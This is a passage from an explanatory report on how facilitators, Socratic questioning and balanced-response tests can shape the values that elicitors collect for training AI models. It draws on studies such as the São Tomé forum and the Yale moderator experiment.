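The researchers tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 political issues. Each participant rated four AI responses, each on a different issue, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Responses that argued for one side scored about 0.75 with that side and below 0.5 with the other. A balanced response, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs, averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. Of the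 eight kinds of response tested, it was the maximum equal approval response on 60% of the issues. The main results use agreement with "I approve of this AI response", which differs slightly from the question Stray first proposed, though ratings of fairness and inclusion followed a similar pattern.

So people who disagree can often approve of the same text, at least when it is a short summary of a familiar political dispute. But on abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced response than for one that took their side. A participant who read a balanced response on school vouchers objected that "There are not two sides of this coin".

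Somebody also has to decide what the sides are. In the example, the organisers sorted parents only by whether they favour alerts. They did not survey any 15-year-olds, who might have found the balanced draft insulting, and they had no category for parents who want chatbots kept away from children altogether. Stray thinks choosing the groups is perhaps the hardest part of the proposal and leaves it open to attack, since somebody could make a position look more widely held than it is. Stray and colleagues suggest representing any sufficiently like-minded group that is large enough. With 400 parents and four sides, a group of 100 would be large enough. But somebody still has to choose the population, the number of sides and the questions used to identify like-minded people.

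Another objection is that equal approval may preserve inequality when one side has much more power. Stray and colleagues answer that the rule gives small groups more weight than their numbers would, that favouring one side would drive the other away from a shared source, and that people often dispute which side is more powerful. They accept that unequal weights may sometimes be right.

Maximum equal approval is a kind of endorsement test applied to each side, and its main gap for this report is that it has no accompanying invariance test. Two balanced drafts, one beginning with safety and the other with privacy, could each get 70% approval from both sides. Either may be fine as an answer to a curious user, but neither would settle whether a model trained on it should send the alert.

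### The argument for relying on a neutral facilitator

The case for using a neutral facilitator to keep the elicitor's framing out has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The elicitor's framing reaches the record through the facilitator's opinions and leading questions.
2. A neutral facilitator offers neither opinions nor leading questions.
3. The need for consensus removes whatever framing remains.

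So the record is free of elicitor framing.

If opinions and leading questions are the only way the elicitor's framing can get in, the first two premises are enough to reach the conclusion, and consensus is an extra safeguard. If they are only the main way, the argument depends heavily on consensus. The second premise is about how the facilitator behaves, but the conclusion requires a claim about the facilitator's effect, and Paul and Lena show that a facilitator can behave neutrally without having a neutral effect. A defender therefore has to argue that other influences are small or that consensus removes them.

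There is a good case for the first premise. If people build their answers during the conversation, they will look for cues, and the facilitator is the nearest source. Critics from both sides can review a printed question before the meeting, but not the follow-ups a facilitator improvises for each participant. Spada and Vreeland found in a randomised experiment that moderators who argued for one option changed how participants voted, even though the researchers limited what the moderators could say.

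The second premise is nearly true by definition if "neutral" means neutral in conduct, so the practical question is whether real facilitators can behave that way. Many plausibly can, since elicitors can screen facilitators for conflicts of interest, train them to use open questions, and check recordings for lapses. They can also give an AI facilitator the same instructions in every conversation and keep full transcripts of what it says. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that a model can't be fully impartial between political viewpoints. But the defender doesn't need perfect neutrality, as long as the lapses are small and the group can correct them.

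Consensus appeals to people who want values for AI that a divided public can accept. The philosopher Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that the main task is to find principles widely held to be fair, rather than the true moral theory, and that researchers should also consider how to search for consensus. Requiring agreement gives each participant something like a veto. If a statement leans towards alerts, the parents who care about confidentiality have a reason to reject it, and the others must then reword it to win them over.

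Larger and more varied groups should make this safeguard stronger. If one participant in ten would notice and reject a slanted phrase, a group of eight would have a 57% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 30 would have a 96% chance. The calculation assumes that people notice a slant independently, which is less likely to hold when the same introduction has influenced them all.

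## How Socratic dialogue elicits values, and what the facilitator still decides

Socratic dialogue is a good test of the argument's second premise because its modern rules forbid the facilitator from stating opinions or steering the group. Elicitors in AI have borrowed from it, as Klingefjord and colleagues did for their chatbot interviews. But the name covers two quite different practices, one from ancient Athens and one that a German philosopher began developing about a century ago.

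### From refutation to agreement

In Plato's early dialogues, Socrates asks someone to define a virtue, draws out the definition's implications, and shows that they contradict something else the person believes. The conversation usually ends with nobody knowing the answer. Socrates is hardly neutral. Nelson (1949) complains in *The Socratic Method*, the English text of a 1922 lecture, that most of Socrates's questions are leading and that the pupils reply with little more than "Undoubtedly, Socrates!"

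Leonard Nelson wanted a stricter version for teaching philosophy. He held that a teacher's assertions must have no influence on what the students conclude. When one of his students wrote up a session and attributed some of the answers to the teacher, Nelson asked, "Have you ever heard me say 'yes' or 'no'?" He also would not ask the class philosophical questions. He opened by asking whether anyone had a question, and if nobody did, he waited.

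Nelson thought this could work because he believed people already possess the basic truths of philosophy and apply them without noticing. Someone who doubts that justice is universal will still be angry to read that farmers are holding back grain to profit from a favourable market. According to Nelson, that person is assuming that everybody has an equal right to have their interests satisfied. The teacher only has to help students work back from the judgement to the principle it rests on, which he called regressive abstraction. If he was right, a teacher who keeps quiet about his own views adds nothing to the result.

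This is close to the archaeologist's view of values that Slovic rejects, and Nelson's own example shows the difficulty with it. A reader who is angry at the farmers might believe in equal rights, or might think that nobody should profit from hunger. The same judgement fits both principles, so the one a group arrives at may depend on which question it pursues. Kelley Ross, who edits the online edition of Nelson's lecture, makes a similar criticism in his preface, saying that the kind of question often implies the form of the answer.

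After Nelson's early death, his student Gustav Heckmann developed the method further (Kucuk, 2023, *The Role Of Experience*). In Heckmann's version, a group looks for an answer that all its members accept. Most people who offer Socratic dialogues today follow some form of this version.

### The steps of a group dialogue

A dialogue usually has five to ten participants, according to APPA's *Group Facilitation*, a guide from an American association of philosophical practitioners. It can last many hours or several days. Brune and Krohn (2005), in *Socratic Dialogue and Ethics*, reprint a statement of the method that three facilitators agreed on for a conference in 1996. Together, the two guides give roughly this order:

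1. The facilitator sets a general question, such as "What is integrity?" In APPA's version the group may choose it, with the facilitator's advice.
2. Participants offer examples from their own lives in which the topic played a part.
3. The group chooses one example. The person who lived it describes it in detail and answers questions, while the facilitator writes each step on a board.
4. The group makes a judgement about the example, for instance by deciding at which step somebody showed integrity.
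5. Participants look for the reasons beneath that judgement.
6. They turn the reasons into a general statement and try it on the other examples. In APPA's version they also look for counterexamples.
7. They revise the statement until everyone accepts it.

A participant or the facilitator may interrupt the dialogue at any time for a meta-dialogue, a conversation about the dialogue itself. Heckmann introduced it so that a group could deal with its procedure and mood separately from the question.

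The 1996 statement gives the facilitator only two rules. One is to help the group clarify its thoughts so that any consensus is genuine, with participants' contradictions resolved and every argument fully considered. The other is to uphold the rules of the dialogue without steering the discussion in a particular direction or taking a position on its content. Schnueriger reports in *Lasst uns gemeinsam nachdenken* that Heckmann also expected the facilitator to insist that people keep to the topic, speak clearly and keep the question in view. Schnueriger calls it an open question how strictly to interpret the rule that facilitators stay out of the content.

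The two rules are hard to keep at once. To make sure a group has considered every argument, the facilitator has to judge which ones it has neglected. Keeping people on topic also means deciding what the topic includes. In Methodenkartei's *Sokratisches Gespräch*, a German guide for schoolteachers, the first rule is that teachers do not give their opinion, and the second is that they steer the conversation along its main thread.

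Nelson was frank about how much he controlled. He ignored questions that students asked too quietly or phrased incoherently, which he estimated eliminated more than half of all questions. When he thought a question was instructive, he drew attention to it by asking, "Who understood what was said just now?" This didn't reveal whether he agreed with it, but the students discussed it because he had picked it out.

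### One dialogue, two records

Suppose an AI company recruits six people to discuss the question "Should a chatbot volunteer unwelcome truths?" and plans to train a model on whatever statement they agree on. Hanna, the facilitator, does not mind which answer wins and keeps to Heckmann's rules throughout. Three participants offer examples:

- Priya asked a chatbot to correct the spelling in a job application. It also pointed out that the job required a driving licence, which she doesn't have.
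- Owen asked for easy meals for his father, who had cancer. The chatbot added how long people at that stage of the illness usually live.
- Marek asked for help with a wedding toast. The chatbot told him that his favourite quotation in it was a fake.

Hanna first has to judge whether the examples are suitable. Under both guides, examples should be simple and about events that are already over, and APPA's guide adds that they should not be too emotional. Owen is still grieving, so she gently sets his example aside. This is kind, and the group probably could not question him calmly. But the cases in which an unwelcome truth does the most harm are likely to be emotional, so excluding them may favour the view that chatbots should speak up, even though the criterion has nothing to do with chatbots.

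The group chooses Priya's example. She says, "I hadn't asked, and it stung, but it saved me an evening." Hanna writes the sentence on the board and then asks Priya to explain part of it. Hanna could reasonably ask about the evening or about not having asked. The table shows how the same group's discussion continues in each case.

| Step | Hanna asks: "What did it save you from?" | Hanna asks: "Why does it matter that you hadn't asked?" |
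|---|---|---|
| Judgement about the example | The chatbot was right to speak up. | The chatbot should have checked with her first. |
| Reason beneath it | People can't ask about a problem they don't know they have. | People should decide for themselves what help they get. |
| Trial on Marek's toast | Without the warning, he would have read out a fake quotation. | He would have said yes if the chatbot had offered to check his facts. |
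| Agreed statement | A chatbot should volunteer an unwelcome truth when it would change what the person does. | A chatbot should ask before it offers an unwelcome truth. |

Both of Hanna's questions are open, and both ask Priya to explain her own words. All six participants could sincerely accept either statement, so both records would pass the endorsement test. But they fail the invariance test, and the difference would affect users. If a user asks for help with the spelling in a business plan whose profit forecast contains an error, a model trained on the first statement would point out the error, while one trained on the second would ask whether the user wants comments on the figures.

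Hanna also chooses the wording she writes on the board. On the first path, a participant named Grace said, "If it matters to them, tell them." Hanna suggested "when it would change what the person does" because it was more precise, and everyone nodded. But a truth can matter to people without changing what they do, and the survival figures might have mattered to Owen in that way. A German teaching guide from Friedrich Verlag recommends checking a sentence with the group before recording it as agreed. This guards against misreporting, but it is weaker against a change in meaning like this one, because participants compare the sentence with their memory of the discussion and never see the other sentences Hanna might have written.

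She also decides when an answer is clear enough. She could accept the first statement, or she could ask how a chatbot would know what a truth will change. If she asked, the group might conclude that the chatbot would often be guessing, and might well then move towards asking first. The 1996 statement says that inquiry should continue until participants hold no conflicting views and have reached clarity. In practice, according to Friedrich Verlag, sessions usually end because time runs out, so it matters which unclear phrases the facilitator pursues.

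A defender of the method could object that this account makes the participants too passive. Grace could have said "But she hadn't asked!" on the first path, and Hanna would then have had to put the point to the group. Over two or three days somebody probably would say it, and both paths might end in the same statement, covering both concerns. This is a good objection for long dialogues, but many elicitors use this style of questioning without the days of discussion. A short interview with a chatbot also has no other participant to bring up what the interviewer passed over.

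The meta-dialogue is another safeguard, since a participant could use it to complain that Hanna keeps returning to the saved evening. But people on the first path can't see the second, so they may not notice anything to complain about. And under APPA's rules, the facilitator answers questions about procedure, so Hanna judges complaints about her own work.

### A dialogue at a bank

*The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI* (Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe, 2025) describes a dialogue about AI held in the department of a Dutch bank that monitors transactions for fraud and terrorist financing. The researchers wanted to know whether the method helps people who work with AI develop virtues such as justice and honesty. Their account shows how a professional facilitator works and how a conversation becomes a list of principles, although they were not collecting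 training data.

Four data scientists, two legal specialists and a compliance and ethics expert took part in one session of about two and a half hours. The researchers paid an outside facilitator to lead it. A note-taker kept minutes because the facilitator expected from experience that an audio recording would inhibit people. The researchers followed the Dutch philosopher Jos Kessels's later version of the method, which treats disagreement as something to learn from and does not aim for consensus.

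With the facilitator's guidance, the group settled on the question "To what extent do we want a machine to track down crime?" Wilders and colleagues explain that "want" kept the discussion away from what is legal or technically possible, and that "to what extent" prompted participants to look for a limit. These reasons are sensible, but the wording also assumes that there is a limit to find.

Each participant then offered an experience, the facilitator checked that it was suitable, and the group voted for a story from one of the legal specialists. The specialist had once taken a call from a customer whose account the bank had frozen. The customer had an Arabic surname and had donated to an Islamic foundation. Procedure required the specialist to say that the freeze was related to terrorism and to transfer the call to the department for such cases. The specialist felt very uncomfortable, but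 a manager confirmed the instruction. The customer turned out to have done nothing wrong.

While the group was reconstructing the story, participants often wanted to give judgements and advice or to argue for automation, sometimes through questions that began "Don't you think that...?" The facilitator cut these short or asked for a rewording, because this phase was only for understanding what had happened. Later, each participant imagined being the employee and described what they would have felt, thought and done. One data scientist would have found the call stressful but accepted the need to investigate. Another would have lost confidence in the system and wanted to protect the customer from it.

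Afterwards, the researchers sorted the minutes into themes and condensed them into 24 short, rule-like statements called maxims. Some disagreements remain in the list. According to one maxim, empathy is important in judging whether someone is a criminal, and according to another, it should play a part only when the machine is uncertain. The group's final insight was that there is a moral obligation to protect human dignity. Wilders and colleagues conclude that the dialogue helped participants develop practical wisdom and the courage to voice ethical concerns.

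The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The researchers had no comparison group and did not measure participants' virtues before or after the session. They acknowledge that the participants never named the virtues, and that they themselves recognised them in the discussion later. Wilders also discloses that he had belonged to a group that practises Socratic dialogue as a hobby.

The story the group chose may have shaped its maxims. The group spent the session on an innocent customer whom the system had treated badly, and only about three of the 24 maxims clearly favour machines. The participants may have held those views beforehand. But if they had chosen a case in which the system caught a criminal whom the staff had missed, the maxims about consistency and scale would plausibly have been more prominent. Nobody ran that session, so the study can't show how much the story mattered.

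Wilders and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on the facilitator, who has to guide the discussion, encourage open inquiry and make people feel safe enough to speak. They warn that without a skilled facilitator, a dialogue may stay superficial. They add that junior staff may not feel free to challenge their superiors, and suggest leaving senior managers out of early sessions or balancing the group. Facilitation helps with this but can't remove differences in power. Their remedy also requires somebody to decide, before the facilitator begins, whom to invite. At the bank, everyone in the room was an employee, so a colleague had to speak for the customer.

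Practitioners had worried about such settings long before. In an essay in Brune and Krohn's book, the consultant Erik Boers reports fears that companies might use Socratic dialogue to manipulate employees, or that facilitators might go easy on critical thinking to please a paying client. Boers doubts that anyone could easily manipulate a group that follows the rules for participants. That may be true of crude manipulation, but in the invented example Hanna's group followed every rule on both paths.

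### Leading people through one's own argument

Some managers and mentors instead use Socratic questions to win people over to their own view, which is sometimes called Socratic persuasion. The adviser breaks an argument into a few key steps, turns each one into a question and asks them in order. Proponents say this is more persuasive than a direct statement because listeners who supply the steps themselves are less defensive. They also value it as a check on the adviser, since an unexpected answer may reveal a mistake in the argument. If the adviser is open to such correction, it can be a considerate and honest way to give advice, especially if the adviser admits to having an opinion.

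A facilitator who wants chatbots to speak up could easily do the same in Hanna's group. They could ask Priya what she did with the evening she saved, then whether she would have found out about the licence in time by herself, and then whether other applicants might be in the same position. None of these questions states an opinion, and a neutral facilitator might ask any of them out of curiosity. The two facilitators would differ in what they did after a surprising answer, so a transcript in which every answer was expected doesn't show which kind of facilitator asked the questions.

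Socratic questioning may make people more willing to accept a conclusion because they worked out the steps themselves. If so, their approval in the endorsement test is weaker evidence that the facilitator did not lead them to it.

### Experiments with a Socratic chatbot

Researchers at Stanford and other universities tested how Socratic questions from a chatbot affect people's opinions, in two experiments with 5,000 participants in total. The chatbot asked open questions about each person's argument and gave no answers or opinions of its own. *Beyond argumentation* reports that people with extreme positions became more moderate after talking to it.

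In the first experiment, participants considered whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns in the United States. The trial's registration, Braley (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, lists five conditions, with a plan for 300 people in each:

- the Socratic chatbot
- writing a paragraph in support of one's view, without AI
- a chatbot that helped people notice and manage their feelings about the issue
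- a chatbot that corrected only grammar and style
- waiting for two minutes, which was about how long the researchers expected the Socratic chat or the paragraph to take.

The second experiment compared the Socratic chatbot with the grammar chatbot on abortion, handgun regulation and voter identification, with 2,000 people planned for each condition. People with extreme views again became more moderate. They also gave more to causes associated with the other party and were less likely to endorse extreme comments. The effect was largest for abortion, where the parties already agreed most. It was concentrated among people who were unsure of their position, who were easily swayed by cues from political leaders, or who had little contact with the other party.

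Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, who built the platform for the experiments, call the effects in the gun experiment "substantial and economically meaningful" in *DELIBERATION.IO*. The scale on their graph of the shift in position ends at 0.4 standard deviations in either direction, so the shift was probably smaller than the framing effect in the disease problem. By the registration's estimate, an experiment of this size could reliably detect a difference of 6 to 10 percentage points in how many people compromised, so the experiment might have missed a smaller difference.

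After a month, only some of the effects had persisted. The effects barely spilled over to issues that people had not discussed with the chatbot. Participants felt as much in control with the Socratic chatbot as in the other conditions. This is somewhat reassuring, but Wu's swapped responses show that people can miss an influence on their answers.

The two accounts differ on whether people argued better. *Beyond argumentation* attributes the moderation to people considering more perspectives, not to better arguments, while Pei and colleagues report more thoughtful arguments. Part of this difference may come from different definitions, because Pei and colleagues' plotted thoughtfulness score includes diversity as well as clarity, coherence and depth. It could have risen just because people mentioned more points of view.

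Moderation may be a sign of better reflection, because someone who has considered only one side of an issue will often become less certain after thinking about the other. The transcript analysis fits this explanation. The comparison conditions also make it unlikely that people's views became more moderate merely because time had passed or they had talked to a chatbot.

But the researchers also hoped people would move toward the centre. Braley's registration lists movement from an extreme stance to a middle position as one of two primary outcomes. A person who starts near the middle, thinks hard and ends up strongly in favour of a ban has reflected just as well, but does not count as a success on that measure. The effect was concentrated among unsure people who respond to cues, but this doesn't settle whether they reflected or were led, because they have the most to gain from reflection and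 are also the easiest to lead.

Chatbots that argue openly, without Socratic restraint, have also moved people towards the centre. In *Depolarization Through Conversations with AI*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran experiments with 1,035 people in which chatbots argued against each participant's most polarised view, which made people less extreme. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) used a chatbot to persuade Americans to take more moderate views on support for Ukraine, which reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points. A static text worked about as well as a chatbot. An elicitor can therefore produce moderation, so moderate views in a record do not show that participants reached them by reflecting.

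Even if the questions treat both sides alike, a shift towards the centre can also change the average record and consistently favour the minority on a lopsided issue. Suppose 80 people in a group of 100 place themselves at +5 on a scale from −5 to +5, and the other 20 at −5. The average is 3. If everyone moves one point towards the middle, the average falls to 2.4, because more people move down than up.

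One could compare the shifts with those in deliberative polls. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* reports that people who discussed policy issues with an AI tended to change their views in the same direction as participants in deliberative polls on the same topics. A control group showed no such pattern. This is some evidence for the reflective explanation, but deliberative polls often narrow the range of opinion too, so both methods could be moving people towards the middle.

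A more direct test would vary the Socratic questions. One chatbot could ask people for the reasons behind their view, as the Stanford chatbot did, and another could ask what they would refuse to give up in a compromise. Both would ask open questions and offer no opinions. If people ended up with about the same views whichever chatbot they used, and some who began in the middle became more decided, reflection would be the better explanation. If each chatbot moved people in a different direction, the questions would be setting that direction. The Stanford comparisons can't distinguish these explanations because they included only one Socratic chatbot.

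## Experiments with human facilitators

To find out whether facilitators change what groups conclude, researchers need to randomly assign different facilitators to many groups that discuss the same questions. Otherwise, differences in what the groups conclude might come from their members rather than their facilitators. Organisers of real discussions rarely allow random assignment, but the government of São Tomé and Príncipe, an island country off the west coast of Africa, did in 2004. Two political scientists used it in a university course three years later.

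### A national forum in São Tomé

Imai and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error*, describe meetings the government held after a military coup and the diplomacy that followed it. Citizens were invited to 56 sites around the country to discuss how the government should spend public money. For each site, the organisers randomly drew three or four discussion leaders from a pool of people in government services and civil society organisations. After an opening session, participants split into groups of about 15 to 20, and each group got one of the leaders at random. The groups then answered a fixed list of questions, such as whether to spend money on local clinics or on hospitals.

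Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, analysed the answers to 12 of these questions. They had data on 148 groups and 41 leaders, or between three and four groups per leader on average. The organisers wanted leaders to keep their own input to a minimum.

If leaders make no difference, the groups that happened to get one leader should answer much like the groups that got another. The analysis of each question has four steps:

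1. Measure how much the groups' answers vary.
2. Work out the average answer among each leader's groups.
3. Calculate what share of the total variation lies between those averages. Statisticians call this share R-squared.
4. Test whether the share is larger than luck alone would plausibly produce.

Some leaders did not run their assigned groups, and large turnouts sometimes required extra meetings. Leaders who picked their own groups would spoil the comparison, so the researchers also prepared a version of the data that replaced each substitute with a leader chosen at random from those who should have gone.

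On many questions, the leader's identity accounted for over a third of the variation. Few people seem to have noticed, since Humphreys and colleagues knew of only one complaint of undue influence by a leader.

This method measures facilitator-specific framing but can't detect common framing, the influence that all leaders share. Suppose that half of the groups would choose hospitals if left alone, that all 41 leaders prefer hospitals, and that a leader who dislikes a group's choice manages to reverse it half the time. Three quarters of the groups would then choose hospitals. But this choice would be equally likely under every leader, so the leader's identity would explain none of the variation, apart from chance. Humphreys and colleagues acknowledge that they can't assess the total effect of leadership. Doing so would require a comparison with groups that had no leader, which the study didn't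 include.

### How much of the third was luck

With 41 leaders and 148 groups, a leader's identity would have explained about 27% (40/147) of the variation on an average question even if the leaders had no influence on their groups. The same thing would happen if 41 people each tossed a coin three or four times, for 148 tosses in total. Some would get only heads and others only tails, so knowing who tossed the coin would seem to explain part of the variation in the results.

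The usual correction, adjusted R-squared, equals 1 minus 147/107 times the unexplained share of the variance. It is considerably lower than the unadjusted figure.

| Variation explained by leader | After allowing for luck |
|---|---|
| 27% | 0% |
| 33% | 8% |
| 40% | 18% |
| 50% | 31% |

Given these numbers, chance alone would produce a share of at least a third on about one question in eight. A share would have to reach about 36% to be statistically significant at the 5% level. "Over one-third" is therefore weak evidence for any single question and a poor guide to how much influence the leaders had.

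The researchers' significance tests are better evidence, because they compare the observed variation with what chance would produce. After allowing for differences between sites, Humphreys and colleagues rejected the hypothesis of no leader effect on seven of the 12 questions at the 5% level, and on nine at the 10% level. If leaders had no effect, we would expect about one rejection at either level. The tests are not independent, because the same groups answered all 12 questions, but seven rejections are still far too many to attribute to chance.

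Humphreys and colleagues also argue that R-squared understates the leaders' power. In their model, a group would choose the first of two options with probability q, a share α of leaders favours that option, and a leader who dislikes the group's choice reverses it with probability β. The final chance of the first option, p, is then q(1 − β) + αβ, and the share of variation that the leaders explain is

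R² = α(1 − α)β² / p(1 − p).

R² can never be larger than β, the share of the choices they dislike that leaders reverse. If the groups and the leaders are both evenly split, R² equals β², so an R² of 25% would mean that leaders reverse half of the choices they dislike. Humphreys and colleagues therefore conclude that R² is a lower bound on how often leaders can impose their will.

The algebra holds for the true share of variation, but the share calculated from 148 groups also includes chance variation. Applying the rule to the uncorrected figure would wrongly imply that leaders who never interfered got their way over a quarter of the time. For an R-squared of one third, the corrected minimum is about 8%. If groups and leaders were evenly split, the model would then give a β of about 29%.

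So the finding that leaders mattered still holds, but the headline figure for the size of their effect is wrong. The corrected effect may still be large enough to worry an elicitor. With an 8% share, a typical leader would shift the chance of a given answer by about 14 percentage points on a question that divides groups evenly.

### Whether leaders pulled groups towards their own views

Who leads a group could affect its answers without moving them toward the leader's own preferences. For example, one leader may let arguments run on while another hurries the group to a decision. To check whether answers moved toward leaders' preferences, Humphreys and colleagues compared the two. They knew the preferences of only 19 leaders, whom they had asked about a week after the meetings.

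Groups' answers tended to match their leaders' preferences. In the data that Imai and Yamamoto re-analysed, 71% of groups chose roads between major centres over village roads when their leader reported the same preference, compared with 51% when the leader reported preferring village roads. The gap was about 50 percentage points for the choice between hospitals and clinics, and 35 for the choice between secondary and primary schools.

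But the late interviews allow other explanations. A leader might have come to share the group's view during the discussion, or might have claimed to agree with the outcome in order to look effective. A leader worried about having overstepped the role might have hidden a preference that the group had adopted.

Imai and Yamamoto calculated how much misreporting it would take to undermine the conclusion that leaders pulled groups their way. For clinics and hospitals, the conclusion is secure only if leaders' reported preferences differed from their original ones no more than 14% of the time. The limit was 25% for schools, 6% for whether a community should spend or invest a windfall, and only 0.2% for roads against public transport. With some further assumptions, including that leaders had originally held the same views as ordinary citizens, the estimated effect on the choice between types of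 road became negative. Imai and Yamamoto call the assumption about leaders' views "rather tenuous", so the negative estimate doesn't show that leaders drove groups away from their own preferences, but it suggests that the late interviews can settle little about leaders' influence.

One argument for the original reading is that the alternatives require leaders who are easily swayed but whose identity still changes what their groups decide. Humphreys and colleagues find this story convoluted, though they admit they can't rule it out. This dispute doesn't affect the tests of whether leaders mattered at all, because everyone knew who had led each group.

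### Moderators who took sides

Spada and Vreeland (2010) avoided this problem in *Participatory Decision Making* by assigning the moderators' preferences. Their participants were 107 students in a Yale political science course, who voted on their own coursework. The students first chose whether to write three short papers or one short and one long paper, and then whether to take only a final exam or a midterm and a final. The whole class had to follow the results, and the students did not know they were part of an experiment.

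Before each secret vote, the students discussed the choice for 15 minutes in 24 groups of about five. For each discussion, the moderator was randomly assigned to stay neutral or back one of the options. A moderator who backed an option read out three short scripted statements in its favour, nodded when students agreed and shook their head when students disagreed. One scripted argument for the long paper was that three short papers require three different ideas. Neutral moderators gave no opinion and avoided such gestures.

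The table shows how many students changed their position. Each student voted twice, for a total of 214 votes. The "popular" options, three short papers and two exams, are the ones most students preferred beforehand.

| Student's view before the discussion | Moderator backed the same option | Moderator was neutral | Moderator backed the other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular option | 0 of 53 | 1 of 69 | 10 of 49 |
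| Unpopular option | 0 of 5 | 6 of 13 | 7 of 8 |
| No preference | – | 8 of 8 | 8 of 9 |
| All | 0 of 58 | 15 of 90 | 25 of 66 |

In the last column, students with no preference simply had a moderator who backed one of the options.

Spada and Vreeland consider the zero in the bottom row their most striking result, and conclude that moderators are better at reinforcing opinions than at changing them. The breakdown only weakly supports this. Of the 58 votes, 53 came from students who already held the popular view, and such students almost never changed their minds with a neutral moderator either. The other five votes, for unpopular options, are therefore the only evidence of reinforcement.

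The evidence that moderators can change opinions is much better. Among students who started with the popular view, 10 of 49 moved away from it when the moderator backed the other option, compared with 1 of 69 when the moderator was neutral. Two of the ten moved only to having no preference, but the gap is still large given that the moderator showed support only through three prepared remarks and some nodding. The students also knew the subject and cared about it, which should have made them harder to sway than people answering an unfamiliar question about chatbots.

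The votes were not independent. Students in the same group heard the same moderator and classmates, so one persuasive speaker could move several of them. A simple comparison of percentages treats each vote as separate evidence, which makes the result look more certain than it is. In the 2013 version of the study, Spada and Vreeland argue that no adjustment is necessary because they formed the groups at random. But random assignment only ensures that group members are no more alike than other students at the start. They may become more alike during the discussion, and each moderator's script applied to a whole group.

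The 2010 version includes models that account for similarities between students in the same group. The effect of backing an unpopular option remained significant at the 5% level in both discussions, but the effect of backing a popular one did not, partly because few students were left to persuade. With only 24 groups, even these models are approximate, but their results match the simple counts on the main point.

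The moderators felt that the script had "paralyzed" them and left them little influence. This and the single complaint in São Tomé suggest that an elicitor can't rely on facilitators or participants to notice when a facilitator is shifting the result.

The researchers also did not separate the effect of the moderator's endorsement from that of the arguments in the script. Some students may have changed their minds because the point about three different ideas was good, and a classmate who made the same point might have been just as persuasive. In the 2010 models, a moderator's support usually had a larger effect than another student's, but Spada and Vreeland had not asked any students to argue for an assigned side, so the comparison is only suggestive.

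### Neutral moderators compared with none

The Yale experiment is good evidence for telling facilitators to keep their opinions to themselves. It can't show that a facilitator who does so has no effect, because every group had a moderator. In the neutral groups, 12 of the 15 votes that changed moved to the popular option. The cause may have been good arguments, pressure from classmates, or something neutral moderators do, such as bringing a discussion to a tidy close.

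Spada and Vreeland summarise a few other studies that come closer to an answer. John Fulwider randomly assigned groups to deliberate with or without a moderator, and reported in 2005 that people were more likely to change their opinions with one. Cynthia Farrar and colleagues compared active and passive moderators, none of whom expressed views, and reported in 2009 that there was no robust difference in participants' opinions on policy.

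These findings are compatible, because neutral moderators with different styles could have similar effects on opinion that still differ from the effect of having no moderator. Farrar's result gives an elicitor less reason to worry about differences between facilitators, but Fulwider's is a reason to worry about effects that facilitators share. Fulwider's result doesn't show that moderators favoured one side, however, since a moderator who draws out quiet members could make people reconsider in every direction.

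Spada and Vreeland suggest that professional moderators may discourage sharp disagreement without meaning to, because they often have training in conflict resolution and want people to have a pleasant day. This could explain why, in laboratory experiments, groups without moderators tend to become more extreme as they talk, whereas participants in deliberative polls, which have moderators, do not. The explanation is only a conjecture, because deliberative polls also differ from laboratory discussions in other ways, including their balanced briefing materials. If it is right, the problem would be easy to miss, since well-trained facilitators would all have the same effect and most organisers would be happy with the result.

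Procedure can also affect opinion when moderators say nothing about the subject. An experiment at Yale randomly assigned groups of students either to talk freely or to let everyone speak once before anyone spoke twice. In the discussion of papers, the turn-taking rule raised support for the unpopular option by about 17 percentage points. In the discussion of exams, opinion shifted the same way by about 8 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The rule treated every student alike and had nothing to do with papers, yet it seems to have helped the minority, probably because its members were heard.

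### Interviewers, and guesses about what they want

By the 1950s, survey statisticians were studying differences between interviewers, which they call interviewer effects. These can come from an interviewer's visible characteristics as well as their behavior.

An interviewer effect that looks negligible in one conversation can greatly reduce the precision of a large study. Suppose differences between interviewers account for 2% of the variation in parents' answers about chatbot alerts. If ten interviewers each talk to 40 parents, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 1 + (40 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.78, so the 400 interviews would be worth about 225 independent ones. With 100 interviewers who each talk to four parents, the factor falls to 1.06 and the interviews would be worth about 377. Using more interviewers does not, though, remove any framing they all share.

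Neutral conduct can't remove the effects of a facilitator's visible characteristics. In São Tomé, the leader's gender remained strongly related to groups' answers on two questions and the leader's age on two others, even when Humphreys and colleagues counted each leader only once. These characteristics accounted for 10% to 20% of the variation between leaders' average results. Older leaders may have had different opinions or run their meetings differently, so conduct could be the cause.

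The Yale data contain a similar hint. Under neutral moderators, 13 of 54 votes changed in groups moderated by men and 2 of 36 in groups moderated by women. But there were only 12 moderators, four of them men, and chance had not balanced the men's groups against the women's. Spada and Vreeland do not try to explain the difference.

A facilitator's age, job or employer may also lead participants to guess which answer is wanted. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics. The Yale students voted by secret ballot and the experiment was hidden from them, so they probably weren't trying to please the researchers, but they could still have deferred to a moderator who seemed to know more. In a later laboratory experiment by J. Y. Park, which built on the Yale method, moderators had more influence when participants thought them more expert. An elicitor's facilitator may well seem expert to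 someone who has never thought about how to train a chatbot.

Spada and Vreeland cite experiments in which people resisted persuasion more after being warned that the speaker intended to persuade them. They recommend telling participants that moderators can influence a discussion. Such a warning might help against a facilitator with an agenda, but it might also make participants suspicious of a fair one and push their answers away from what they think the facilitator wants.

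The pressure to guess was probably stronger in São Tomé, where some leaders were public officials and groups were discussing the government's budget. People may have kept unwelcome views to themselves, or a leader may have reported a conclusion that few in the group held. Humphreys and colleagues note that an outsider often can't tell which of these happened.

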